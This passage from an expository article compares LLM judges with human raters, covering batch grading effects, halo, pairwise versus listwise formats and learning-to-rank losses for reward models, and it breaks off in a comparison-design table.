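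The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. The larger one changed much less. When the researchers used the verdicts as rewards to train other models, separate calls led to better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Scoring several criteria in one call can also make the scores too similar. Researchers who study human examiners call this halo. A good overall impression raises the marks for grammar, argument and everything else. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that remained after a statistical model accounted for the essays and judges. When six inexpensive LLM judges marked Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median correlation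 from 0.31 to 0.16. In a matched comparison on two sets of English essays, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same judges on seven public benchmarks, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is less than the number of calls would suggest. The choice hardly affected how the LLM judges compared with Jev, the decision model. Of 27 accuracy comparisons with Jev, 8 showed a significant difference with separate calls and 7 with whole rubrics. For capable judges, then, the case for separate calls is strongest when the individual sub-scores matter, such as in feedback to a student.

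### Range and streak effects in people

People's ratings also depend on what else they see. In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item by combining its position between the lowest and highest items in view with the share of the other items it beats. Suppose an essay worth 6 appears with essays worth 2, 4, 8 and 10. It is halfway up the range and beats half the others, so on a five-point scale it gets a 3. If the others are worth 2, 3, 4 and 10, it is still halfway up the range but beats three of the four. If both parts count equally, its rating rises to 3.5.

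In the colour experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue items appeared shifted which colours people classified as blue. The mix of colours also affected how similar the colours seemed to people when they weren't sorting them into categories, so the effect isn't only on how people use labels.

Hida and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies the model included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where 53% were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25.3 points. A judge that spread its verdicts more evenly within each batch would produce this pattern, but one balanced review isn't much evidence, and the pattern was less clear in GPT-5-mini.

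The tendency to avoid a second acceptance has a closer human parallel. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of experienced decision-makers:

- US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one.
- Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one, comparing pitches in the same location. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.
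- Indian loan officers reviewed applications in random order. Among those with moderate approval rates and no bonus for accuracy, the previous decision reversed up to 9% of decisions. Stronger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect.

The most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. After a strong application, a loan officer expects a weaker one. Another possibility is contrast, in which the next application looks worse beside the strong one. For the asylum judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case had no further effect once the researchers controlled for the decision on it. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but the measures of quality were imperfect, so contrast remains possible.

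### What the remedies cost

The most reliable remedy is to grade each item in its own prompt. This is cheaper than it used to be because many providers now store instructions they have already processed and charge about a tenth of the usual price to reuse them. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 200. The table gives the input cost per answer in full-price tokens, excluding the judge's output and the one-time cost of storing the instructions.

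| Method | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Alone, instructions at full price | 1,200 |
| Alone, stored instructions | 300 |
| Batch of 25, instructions at full price | 240 |
| Batch of 25, stored instructions | 204 |
| Batch of 25 in nine orders, stored instructions | 1,836 |

Grading each item alone costs five or six times as much as batching, but only about 50% more with stored instructions. Voting over nine orderings of the items costs far more than either and leaves over half the flips between batches. The discount for stored instructions applies only if they come before the answer and meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Shorter instructions get no discount, but batching also saves less on them.

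Developers who run their own models can also restrict the model's attention so that each item and its verdict depend only on the instructions and that item, even when many items share a prompt. This works only if the item's label and numbered position in the text don't depend on its place in the batch.

Cheaper fixes help less:

- **Smaller batches.** With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on Xie and Alanwar's ambiguous tasks already differed from single-item grading. With 50, the range was 12% to 23%.
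- **A new threshold.** Adjusting the pass mark so that batches accept as many items as single-item grading reduced the disagreement of the fifteen-batch majority only from 12.6% to 10.4%.
- **Telling the judge what to expect.** Hida and colleagues added the true share of relevant studies to the batch prompts. It didn't change any of Llama's 6,642 decisions, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy showed no clear improvement.

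An evaluator who wants the context to count, as when a grant panel judges each proposal against the standard of the others, can shuffle the batches and fit a model like Li and Ding's, which needs no extra calls. Other evaluators who want to keep batching can test it without human grades. They can grade a sample of items one at a time, then split into batches at random in two different ways, and once more with the labels renamed. Batching is probably safe for that task if changing the batches alters hardly more decisions than renaming the labels does, and if the batched decisions mostly match those made on single items.

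## Why people and LLM judges respond differently

Comparing outputs side by side often helps human judges, but the results for LLM judges are mixed. At least six differences between people and models could explain this. Researchers have measured some of these differences and inferred others from results that also have other explanations.

| Possible reason | Evidence so far | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
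| People tire and forget when they read several items | Mostly inferred | Give people the same items in small and large sets, with and without notes |
| People can look back and revise their answers | Mostly inferred | Let half of the judges, human and model, revise a first answer |
| People differ in strictness, while one model applies one standard | Measured for people, less clear for models | Split the items among several models, some stricter than others |
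| Models share errors with one another | Measured | Compare agreement among models, among people and between the two |
| Models avoid calling ties | Measured, with conflicting results | Include pairs of equal quality and offer everyone the same tie option |
| People and models attend to different cues | Measured | Change one cue and keep everything else the same |

### The same two formats for people and a model

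In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo score a small chatbot's answers one at a time, from 1 to 7, and also compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the scores implied the same result as the direct comparison.

The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of about 42,000 by the model. In most of these mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of the comparisons by people and 9% of those by the model. Even so, the formats matched little more often than they would by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 for people and 0.06 for the model. Answers that got conflicting results tended to be close in quality, so random error probably explains some of the mismatches.

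The share of ties fell by about 10 points for both kinds of judge when they switched to pairs:

| | Ties from single scores | Ties in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The model produced more ties than people in either format, but changing the format affected both about equally. The human and model figures for pairs aren't quite comparable, because Bansal and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. The model's 47.1% therefore includes ties caused by position bias as well as real ones.

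These results conflict with the studies by Tripathi and colleagues and by Landesberg, in which models rarely called a tie. The difference may come as much from the instructions and how researchers count ties as from the models.

People and the model also reacted alike in a second experiment. Bansal and colleagues trained two programs to choose the best of 64 chatbot answers, one using the model's scores and the other using its pairwise choices, and measured how much each raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model. When people judged the results in pairs, the program trained on choices raised it by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the program trained on choices raised it by 4.3 points and the one trained on scores by 5.0. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, the program trained on the same format as the evaluation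 again did better.

### Three proposals for people, two for models

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research questions. For each question, four of the researchers saw the three proposals together, scored each from 1 to 5, ranked them with ties allowed, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers.

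To see whether these judgments reflected more than personal taste, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion.

Discussion accounts for only part of that increase. Agreement among confident judgments was already 59% before discussion, and agreement across all judgments fell slightly afterwards, to 49%. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so chance could explain the 9-point gain among confident judgments.

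The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these judgments 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time when it compared proposals in pairs and 58% when it scored them one at a time.

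On a test of this length, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the 19 models, scored 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, at 41%. A score below chance may be bad luck, but it can also mean the model relies on a cue that the researchers ignored.

The gap between 60% and 77% can't tell us what the format contributed, because people and models did different tasks:

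| | Researchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals in view | three, all for the same question | two, usually for different questions, or one |
| Task | give their own scores and ranking | predict a particular researcher's scores |
| Revision | after talking to a colleague | no discussion |
| Judgments included | labels only from confident judgments with a clear gap | every pair |

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so no researcher had compared them side by side. The label for each of these pairs comes from scores that one researcher gave in two separate sets of three, whereas the models were given the two proposals together.

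When Baig and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for its own judgment instead of a prediction, its accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's accuracy also depends heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

Comparing Fable 5 with itself is a cleaner test, and it shows that the format hardly mattered, since 60% and 58% differ by about two pairs. Reasoning effort mattered more. Raising it from low to maximum increased Fable 5's accuracy by 12 points in both formats. There is no matching comparison for people, because the researchers never judged proposals singly or in pairs.

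### Reading, remembering and revising

Researchers sometimes misread proposals, even though they had 90 minutes to judge 15 of them, or six minutes for each text of roughly 280 words. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions, and attributed 17% mainly to one researcher misreading a proposal and another 6% to confusing text.

Reading errors are therefore common enough to matter, but this result doesn't show that larger sets cause more of them, because everyone saw three proposals. It also doesn't measure forgetting. A study could do so by letting some judges reread earlier items and hiding those items from others. If memory is the problem, hiding the items should harm judgments more in larger sets.

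A model doesn't have to remember earlier essays while it reads later ones, because the whole prompt remains available as it writes. It may still use a long prompt badly. For example, models did worse at ranking 100 documents in one call than with a sliding window. A fair test would separate the effect of the number of items from that of total length, for example by comparing four long answers with sixteen short ones with the same total length.

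People can also go back and change a mark, whereas a model normally can't erase a verdict once it has written it. In a batch, the earlier verdicts influence the later ones. Reasoning before the answer gives the model a chance to reconsider, but among the models tested, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both of TASTE's formats.

For people, revising after a discussion may do more than average out random errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' original scores with those of their discussion partners, agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 68% for confident judgments after discussion. A partner can point out a misread sentence, an error that averaging can't correct. But these figures come from only 44 and 58 comparisons, and the models had no equivalent discussion. Letting two models discuss and revise their scores would make the comparison between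 people and models fairer.

### One standard or many

Comparisons help groups of people partly because each judge's strictness cancels out. TASTE provides weak evidence of this. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, the scores agreed with the labels 83% of the time, compared with 77% overall. In the overall figure, different people often scored the two proposals, so a strict scorer could lower one but not the other. The gap may also exist because the two figures cover different sets of pairs.

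People differ from one another in more than how strict they are. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines how reviewers of scientific papers turn scores on separate criteria, such as soundness and presentation, into an overall score. It estimates a common rule for each group of reviewers, assuming only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. The variation left unexplained was 1.251 for human reviewers, 0.321 for GPT-4o and 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B.

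GPT-4o therefore came much closer than people to applying one rule throughout. But Llama was almost as inconsistent as a group of human reviewers, so using only one model doesn't guarantee consistent judgments. The human figure also combines differences between reviewers with each reviewer's own inconsistency. Separating the two would require many reviews from each person.

These differences can change decisions. Using a simplified model of peer review, Kitch and Shah estimated that nearly 16% of decisions for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, would change if all reviewers combined the criteria in the same way. In TASTE, 21% of the disagreements between researchers arose mainly because they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

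Pairwise comparison doesn't remove differences in what reviewers value, because a reviewer who cares mainly about novelty will prefer the more novel paper in either format.

Human examiners differ in strictness, and an evaluator could reproduce this with models by dividing the items among several LLM judges, some stricter than others. If comparisons then helped the models as much as they help examiners, differences in strictness would explain much of why comparisons usually help examiners more.

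### Errors that models share

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among models with agreement among people. In one dataset, five models and three people scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two judges:

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
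|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. The models must share some tendencies that people don't. The gap in agreement was smaller for task quality, which is whether an answer met requirements that a judge can check.

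Shared tendencies limit what a panel of models can achieve. If all the scores have the same spread and every pair of judges has the average correlation, the mean of k models correlates with one person at

r = r₁ √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r₂))

Here r₁ is the correlation between a model and a person, and r₂ is the correlation between two models. For acceptable language, using five models instead of one would raise the correlation with a person from 0.21 to 0.30, and no number of models could raise it above 0.35. One other person reaches 0.36, and the limit for a large panel of people is 0.60. Panels of models look better for task quality, where their limit is 0.57 and one other person reaches 0.47.

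Fine-tuning on human labels didn't remove the gap either. On a separate set of medical answers, the fine-tuned models used a much wider range of scores, but the correlation with human judgments rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Comparing a model with the average of several people's judgments can overstate how well it agrees with people, because the average is steadier than any one person's. On task quality, the correlation between a model and the average of three people was 0.519, compared with 0.474 between two people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared models and people with the same target, the models' advantage disappeared.

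In the medical dataset's pairwise choices, models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at 0.128, so shared errors appear in pairs as well as in single scores. For the single scores, the average correlation was 0.180 between models and 0.093 between a model and a person. We can't tell from these figures whether pairs made shared errors worse, because kappa and correlation measure agreement differently. Many of the models were small or old by current standards.

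### Different cues

TASTE hid the question that proposals answered to test how this cue affected models' judgments. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how closely it answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, models based their verdict mainly on that question in 42% of their explanations, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question, while average accuracy on the other pairs did not change. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because 17 points is only about three pairs per model.

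Baig and colleagues also asked the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's answers about importance had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers'. Its answers about novelty had a correlation of 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the researchers'. The pattern was similar for the other four models in this analysis. The models could apparently identify a quality that the researchers favoured, but it had little bearing on their own preferences. These are only correlations, and the researchers may have preferred the novel proposals for other strengths.

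Position bias can't explain why the best model agreed with the labels so much less often than people did. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probabilities from Qwen3.7-Max, the most affected model, by an average of 25 points, but rerunning the same prompt changed them by 16. Position therefore accounts for only part of the 25-point change. For Fable 5, both changes were about 4 points.

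*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) used the same format for people and models. Users submitted a dataset and a task, read two reports written by AI agents, and chose the better one without knowing which models had written them. Three LLM judges then judged 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the users 66% to 67% of the time. Only one user voted on each pair, so we don't know how often two users would have agreed.

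The judges favoured different features from the users:

| Feature | Users chose the report with more | LLM judges did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Tool calls, such as running code | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

The LLM judges' explanations emphasised validation and statistical support. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time. Users may have cared less about correctness, but the judges had decided which report was more correct, and users may have missed the errors or disagreed that they were errors.

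The disagreements didn't average out when Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models that had written the reports. The three judges' rankings correlated with the users' ranking at 0.46 to 0.64. Even a perfect judge's correlation would be below 1, since each model appeared in only about 83 of the comparisons. But if a judge consistently undervalues figures, more votes won't correct its ranking of models that differ in how much they use them.

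The people and the LLM judges all compared two reports, so the number of items in view can't explain these differences. They might arise because the users were judging work on their own problems and knew what they needed. To isolate the effect of figures, researchers could remove some figures from a copy of each report and show both versions to new groups of people and models.

### The missing experiment

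To find out whether a format affects people and models differently, researchers need to test both kinds of judge in each format. The four studies of people and models cover these combinations:

| Study | Formats used by people | Formats used by models |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | single scores, pairs | single scores, pairs |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, medical answers | single scores, pairs | single scores, pairs |
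| Sun and colleagues | pairs | pairs |
| Baig and colleagues | sets of three | single scores, pairs |

None of these studies had both people and models judge sets of three or more outputs. Choi and colleagues gave both groups moral dilemmas with two and four options, but the judges chose an action instead of assessing the quality of a text, and the added options were often better than the original two.

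The missing experiment would use texts with an independent measure of quality. Researchers would randomly assign people and model runs to single scoring, pairs or sets of four, with the same instructions, tie option and opportunity to revise. The result of interest is a difference between two differences:

(people's accuracy in sets − people's accuracy in pairs) − (models' accuracy in sets − models' accuracy in pairs)

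Suppose people's accuracy fell from 75% in pairs to 70% in sets, while models' accuracy rose from 68% to 70%. Subtracting the models' change from the people's change would give −7 points, even though both groups were equally accurate in sets. The same calculation for single scores and pairs, using the share of ties in Bansal and colleagues' data, gives only 0.4 points. If the result for sets were also close to zero, findings about people would be a better guide to choosing a format for models. If it weren't, researchers could repeat the experiment with notes, no chance to revise, or one cue hidden, and see which change narrowed the gap.

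## Training rankers and reward models on lists or pairs

An evaluator can use rankings of four summaries to learn how good those four are, while a developer can use the same rankings to train a model to score summaries that no judge has seen. In learning-to-rank, a program learns to order new items, such as web pages for a search query, from examples that have been judged. A reward model does this for chatbot answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high numbers.

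When judgments are used to train a model, one noisy comparison per pair may be enough if there are many pairs, because the model combines what it learns from all of them. Systematic errors, however, do more harm in training than in evaluation. If judges favour long answers, the reward model will learn to favour them, and a chatbot trained with it will learn to write them.

A developer can choose between pairs and lists at several points, and the choices are independent:

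| | Narrower choice | Wider choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the judge | winner of a pair | ranking of a set |
| Loss used in training | compares two scores at a time | uses all the set's scores together |
| What the trained model reads | one item | all the items in the set |

### RankNet, ListNet and ListMLE

The loss measures how badly a model's scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, which compares two documents returned for the same query. If document i should rank above document j, the loss is

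log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. If the better document scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

RankNet learns from pairs but scores each document alone, because running a model on every pair would be too slow for many applications. It can also learn from ties, since its loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. In a test on artificial data, adding ties to the training set made almost no difference. The model ordered 68.8% of new pairs correctly when trained with ties and 69.0% when trained without them.

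Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that the pairwise approach ignores the fact that ranking is a task on whole lists. Their method, ListNet, turns the scores for a query into each document's chance of coming first:

Pᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

It converts the judges' labels into target chances Pᵢ* in the same way. The loss is

−(P₁* log P₁ + … + Pₙ* log Pₙ)

Suppose judges give documents A, B, C and D relevance grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The targets are then 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The loss is 0.95, the lowest possible, if the model's scores equal the grades, and rises to 1.35 if the model swaps the scores of A and B. ListNet's full definition compares the probabilities of all possible orders, but ten documents have 3.6 million orders, so developers use this simpler version.

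ListMLE, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, uses the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order:

−log P(ranking)

With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, the model picks A first with probability 0.644, then B with probability 0.665, then C over D with probability 0.731. The probability of the correct order is the product of these, 0.313, and the loss is 1.16.

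### Errors at the top of the list

Web searchers look mostly at the first few results, so swapping A and B does more harm than swapping C and D. The table shows how much each swap adds to the loss in this example, with RankNet's loss summed over all six pairs.

| Loss | Scores of A and B swapped | Scores of C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ListNet | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| ListMLE | 0.76 | 1.00 |

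RankNet penalizes reversing the top two items, A and B, as much as reversing the last two, because each error reverses one pair by the same margin. ListNet puts about seven times as much weight on the error at the top. ListMLE penalizes the error at the bottom more, which is the wrong priority for a search engine. In the error at the top, A's score is too low and B's is too high. B's high score makes it a more probable second choice, which offsets part of the penalty. An error in the last two places has no later choice to offset it.

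A listwise loss therefore doesn't necessarily prevent errors at the top of the list. Xia and colleagues left penalties that depend on position to future work. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), which trains models to rank medical procedures, includes a later variant, PListMLE, that weights positions differently.

Pairwise losses can also prioritize the top of the ranking. The same work describes LambdaLoss, which multiplies each pair's loss by how much swapping the two documents would change nDCG, a measure of search quality. Under a common version of nDCG, swapping A and B changes the score by 0.157 and swapping C and D changes it by 0.007, so the first pair gets about 21 times the weight. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) traces this approach to LambdaRank, a 2006 successor to RankNet, and classifies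 it as listwise even though it works on pairs.

ListNet can also give a correct ordering a higher loss than a tie, if the gap between the scores is much larger than the grades imply. Suppose two documents have grades of 1 and 0. If the model scores them 4 and 0, the loss is 1.09, compared with 0.69 for a tie. Xia and colleagues consider this a weakness, and it is one if only the order matters. But if the grades show how close two documents are, a developer may want the model to learn that as well.

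### Early and recent comparisons

According to Xia and colleagues, listwise methods usually outperformed pairwise ones in early experiments. In their own experiments, they compared ListMLE only with other listwise methods. On artificial lists of 15 items, ListMLE put 92% of new lists in exactly the right order. The figure for ListNet ranged from 77% to 92%, depending on the formula that turned ranks into target scores. ListMLE again did best on OHSUMED, a set of 106 medical search queries.

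Judges had marked each document in OHSUMED as definitely, possibly or not relevant, and the researchers randomly picked one full order that fitted those grades. Because the judges did not rank the documents themselves, the experiment is evidence about the loss but not about whether judges should rank documents.

Pairwise and listwise losses are both still in use. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) trains search models with RankNet, a pairwise loss, and ListNet, a listwise one. *MagicSelector* (2026), which trains a model to choose tools for AI agents, first labels single tools as relevant or irrelevant, then switches to a ListNet-style loss.

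Which loss works better can depend on the model. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) trained neural networks to help match donor hearts with patients. With four pieces of information per case, the pairwise loss scored slightly higher than the listwise loss on the study's measure of life-years gained (3,298 to 3,292). With 34, the listwise loss scored higher (3,302 to 3,300). The researchers suggest that many pairwise comparisons stabilize a simple model, while a richer one can use the whole ranking. Both differences are below 0.2%, so this is weak evidence for either loss.

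### How InstructGPT used rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

When the developers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in one pass. The pairs also share whatever errors the judge made in the ranking.

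The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model processes them in the same training step and averages their losses:

loss = −(average over all pairs of log[logistic(r_better − r_worse)])

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. For each pair, the formula is the same as RankNet's. InstructGPT therefore used rankings as labels, a pairwise loss, and a reward model that read one answer at a time.

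### Fitting whole rankings or splitting them

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares InstructGPT's method with fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings. It assumes that judges follow that model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but with enough rankings, fitting whole rankings has the smaller error. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, the gap was larger when each ranking had nine answers than when it had four.

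The formulas given earlier for nearly equal items show how much information splitting loses. The last two columns give the value of one ranking in independent comparisons:

| Answers ranked | Pairs implied | Value if split | Value if fitted whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting a ranking of four outputs into pairs loses about 6% of its information, and splitting a ranking of nine loses about 12%. A developer could make up for this by collecting a few more rankings, so the loss would be hard to detect in most training experiments.

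The advantage also holds only for large datasets. When the number of rankings is limited, Zhu and colleagues' error bound for whole rankings grows with the number of answers, while their bound for split pairs doesn't. They think this is because their proof for whole rankings is too loose, not because the method is worse. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) describe the same problem in other work, where guarantees stayed the same or got worse as rankings got longer. Their own theory shows that longer rankings do help if the algorithm chooses informative sets. But according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), Lee and colleagues' experiments favoured splitting the rankings into pairs.

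How a developer uses estimated rewards can matter more than how the developer fits them. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward does much worse on average than choosing the best answer, however many comparisons the developer collects. An answer that judges rarely saw can get a high estimate by luck and be chosen because of that error. Lowering the estimates for rarely compared answers solves the problem, which can occur with both pairs and rankings.

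### List labels at equal cost

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but are more work for annotators. At the pace of OCR's examiners, the theoretical gain from ranking four scripts instead of comparing pairs was 28% per hour. Splitting the rankings into pairs would reduce the gain to 20%.

An AI judge's workload is naturally measured in queries. Katkuri and colleagues compared lists with pairs, using the same number of queries for each. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna judged pictures of the robot's attempts by how close each was to completing the task. In each of 182 training rounds, it answered four queries, comparing two pictures or ranking three, four or five in each. A reward model learned from the answers, and the robot learned from the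 reward model.

The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Labels and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, fitted whole | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, fitted whole | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, fitted whole | 81% | 54% | 26% |
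| Rankings of 5, split | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Across the three tasks, pairs averaged 55%, and the six ranking methods averaged between 45% and 60%. Rankings showed no consistent advantage, even though comparing the formats by number of queries favours them. This is because a query with four images has twice as many as a query with two, and its answer gives preferences for more pairs.

Fitting whole rankings was also no better than splitting them into pairs. The only sizeable difference in favour of whole rankings, 26% against 7% for pressing the button, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

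But five runs are too few to rule out a useful gain. When the researchers cut the drawer task to one ranking of three per round, the success rate fell to 49%, and even the 40-point gap between this and four pairs per round was not statistically significant. The reduced version used 182 queries instead of 728, so it did not compare lists with pairs at an equal number of queries.

### Reward models that read several answers

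A listwise loss doesn't by itself let the trained model compare answers. *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb* (2025) points out that models trained with a loss like ListNet's still score each listing alone, so they can't account for how listings affect one another. For a model to read several items together, its input has to change, which is a separate choice from the loss.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model that reads a prompt, often with an image or video, followed by all the candidate answers. It scores every answer in one pass. In training, the loss is

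−log(e^r_best / (e^r₁ + … + e^rₙ))

where r_best is the score of the answer that people preferred. This is the first step of ListMLE, the choice of the best item, without the steps that order the rest. With two answers, it is the same as RankNet's loss.

They compared this model with one that read answers one at a time and learned from pairs, using the same 73,000 training examples. Averaged over six tests, reading answers together raised accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with reward models built on Molmo2-4B, and from 63.0% to 65.1% with those built on Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen, the joint model was better at picking the best of four answers, scoring 58.8% compared with 49.6% for images and 47.5% compared with 40.6% for videos. But it was worse on all three tests that compared two answers about images.

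These gains don't show that ranking labels are better, because the two models differed in both their input and their training loss. A more direct test had the models read the answers together and changed only the loss. Training on the full order averaged 63.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for training on the best answer alone, so ranking the other answers didn't improve accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B itself. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced those that scored well compared with the others. With joint scoring, its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With single scoring, it rose to 55.8%, even though this was the best result from several settings. Joint scoring suits this kind of training because only the differences within each group of four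 count. It was also up to 3.9 times as fast for four answers about a video, because the reward model processed the video only once.

The drawback, as in batch grading, is that an answer's reward can depend on the other answers in the group. The model scores the first answer before processing the others and the fourth after processing three. The researchers shuffled the answers in training to discourage position bias, but that doesn't remove the influence of the other answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also puts several solutions in one prompt, to find the first mistake in each, and reports a failure caused by earlier solutions influencing later ones.

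Airbnb's own method avoids part of this problem because a listing's score depends on the other listings but not on the order in which the model receives them. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of listings, Airbnb uses the method only in a second stage, after a faster model has narrowed the list. If a reward model's scores do depend on order, a developer can score the same answers in several random orders and check how often the top answer changes.

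## Planning and checking a study

Suppose a team wants to rank 13 answers to the same question, each from a different chatbot. Comparing every pair takes 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 comparisons. The judge reads two answers each time, for a total of 156 readings. Thirteen sets of four can cover the same 78 pairs with 52 readings.

### Thirteen answers in thirteen sets

To build the sets, the team numbers the answers from 0 to 12. The first set holds answers 0, 1, 3 and 9. The team forms each later set by adding 1 to every number in the previous set, with 0 following 12.

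| Set | Answers | Set | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 9 | 8 | 7, 8, 10, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 9 | 8, 9, 11, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 10 | 9, 10, 12, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6, 12 | 11 | 10, 11, 0, 6 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 7, 0 | 12 | 11, 12, 1, 7 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 8, 1 | 13 | 12, 0, 2, 8 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 9, 2 | | |

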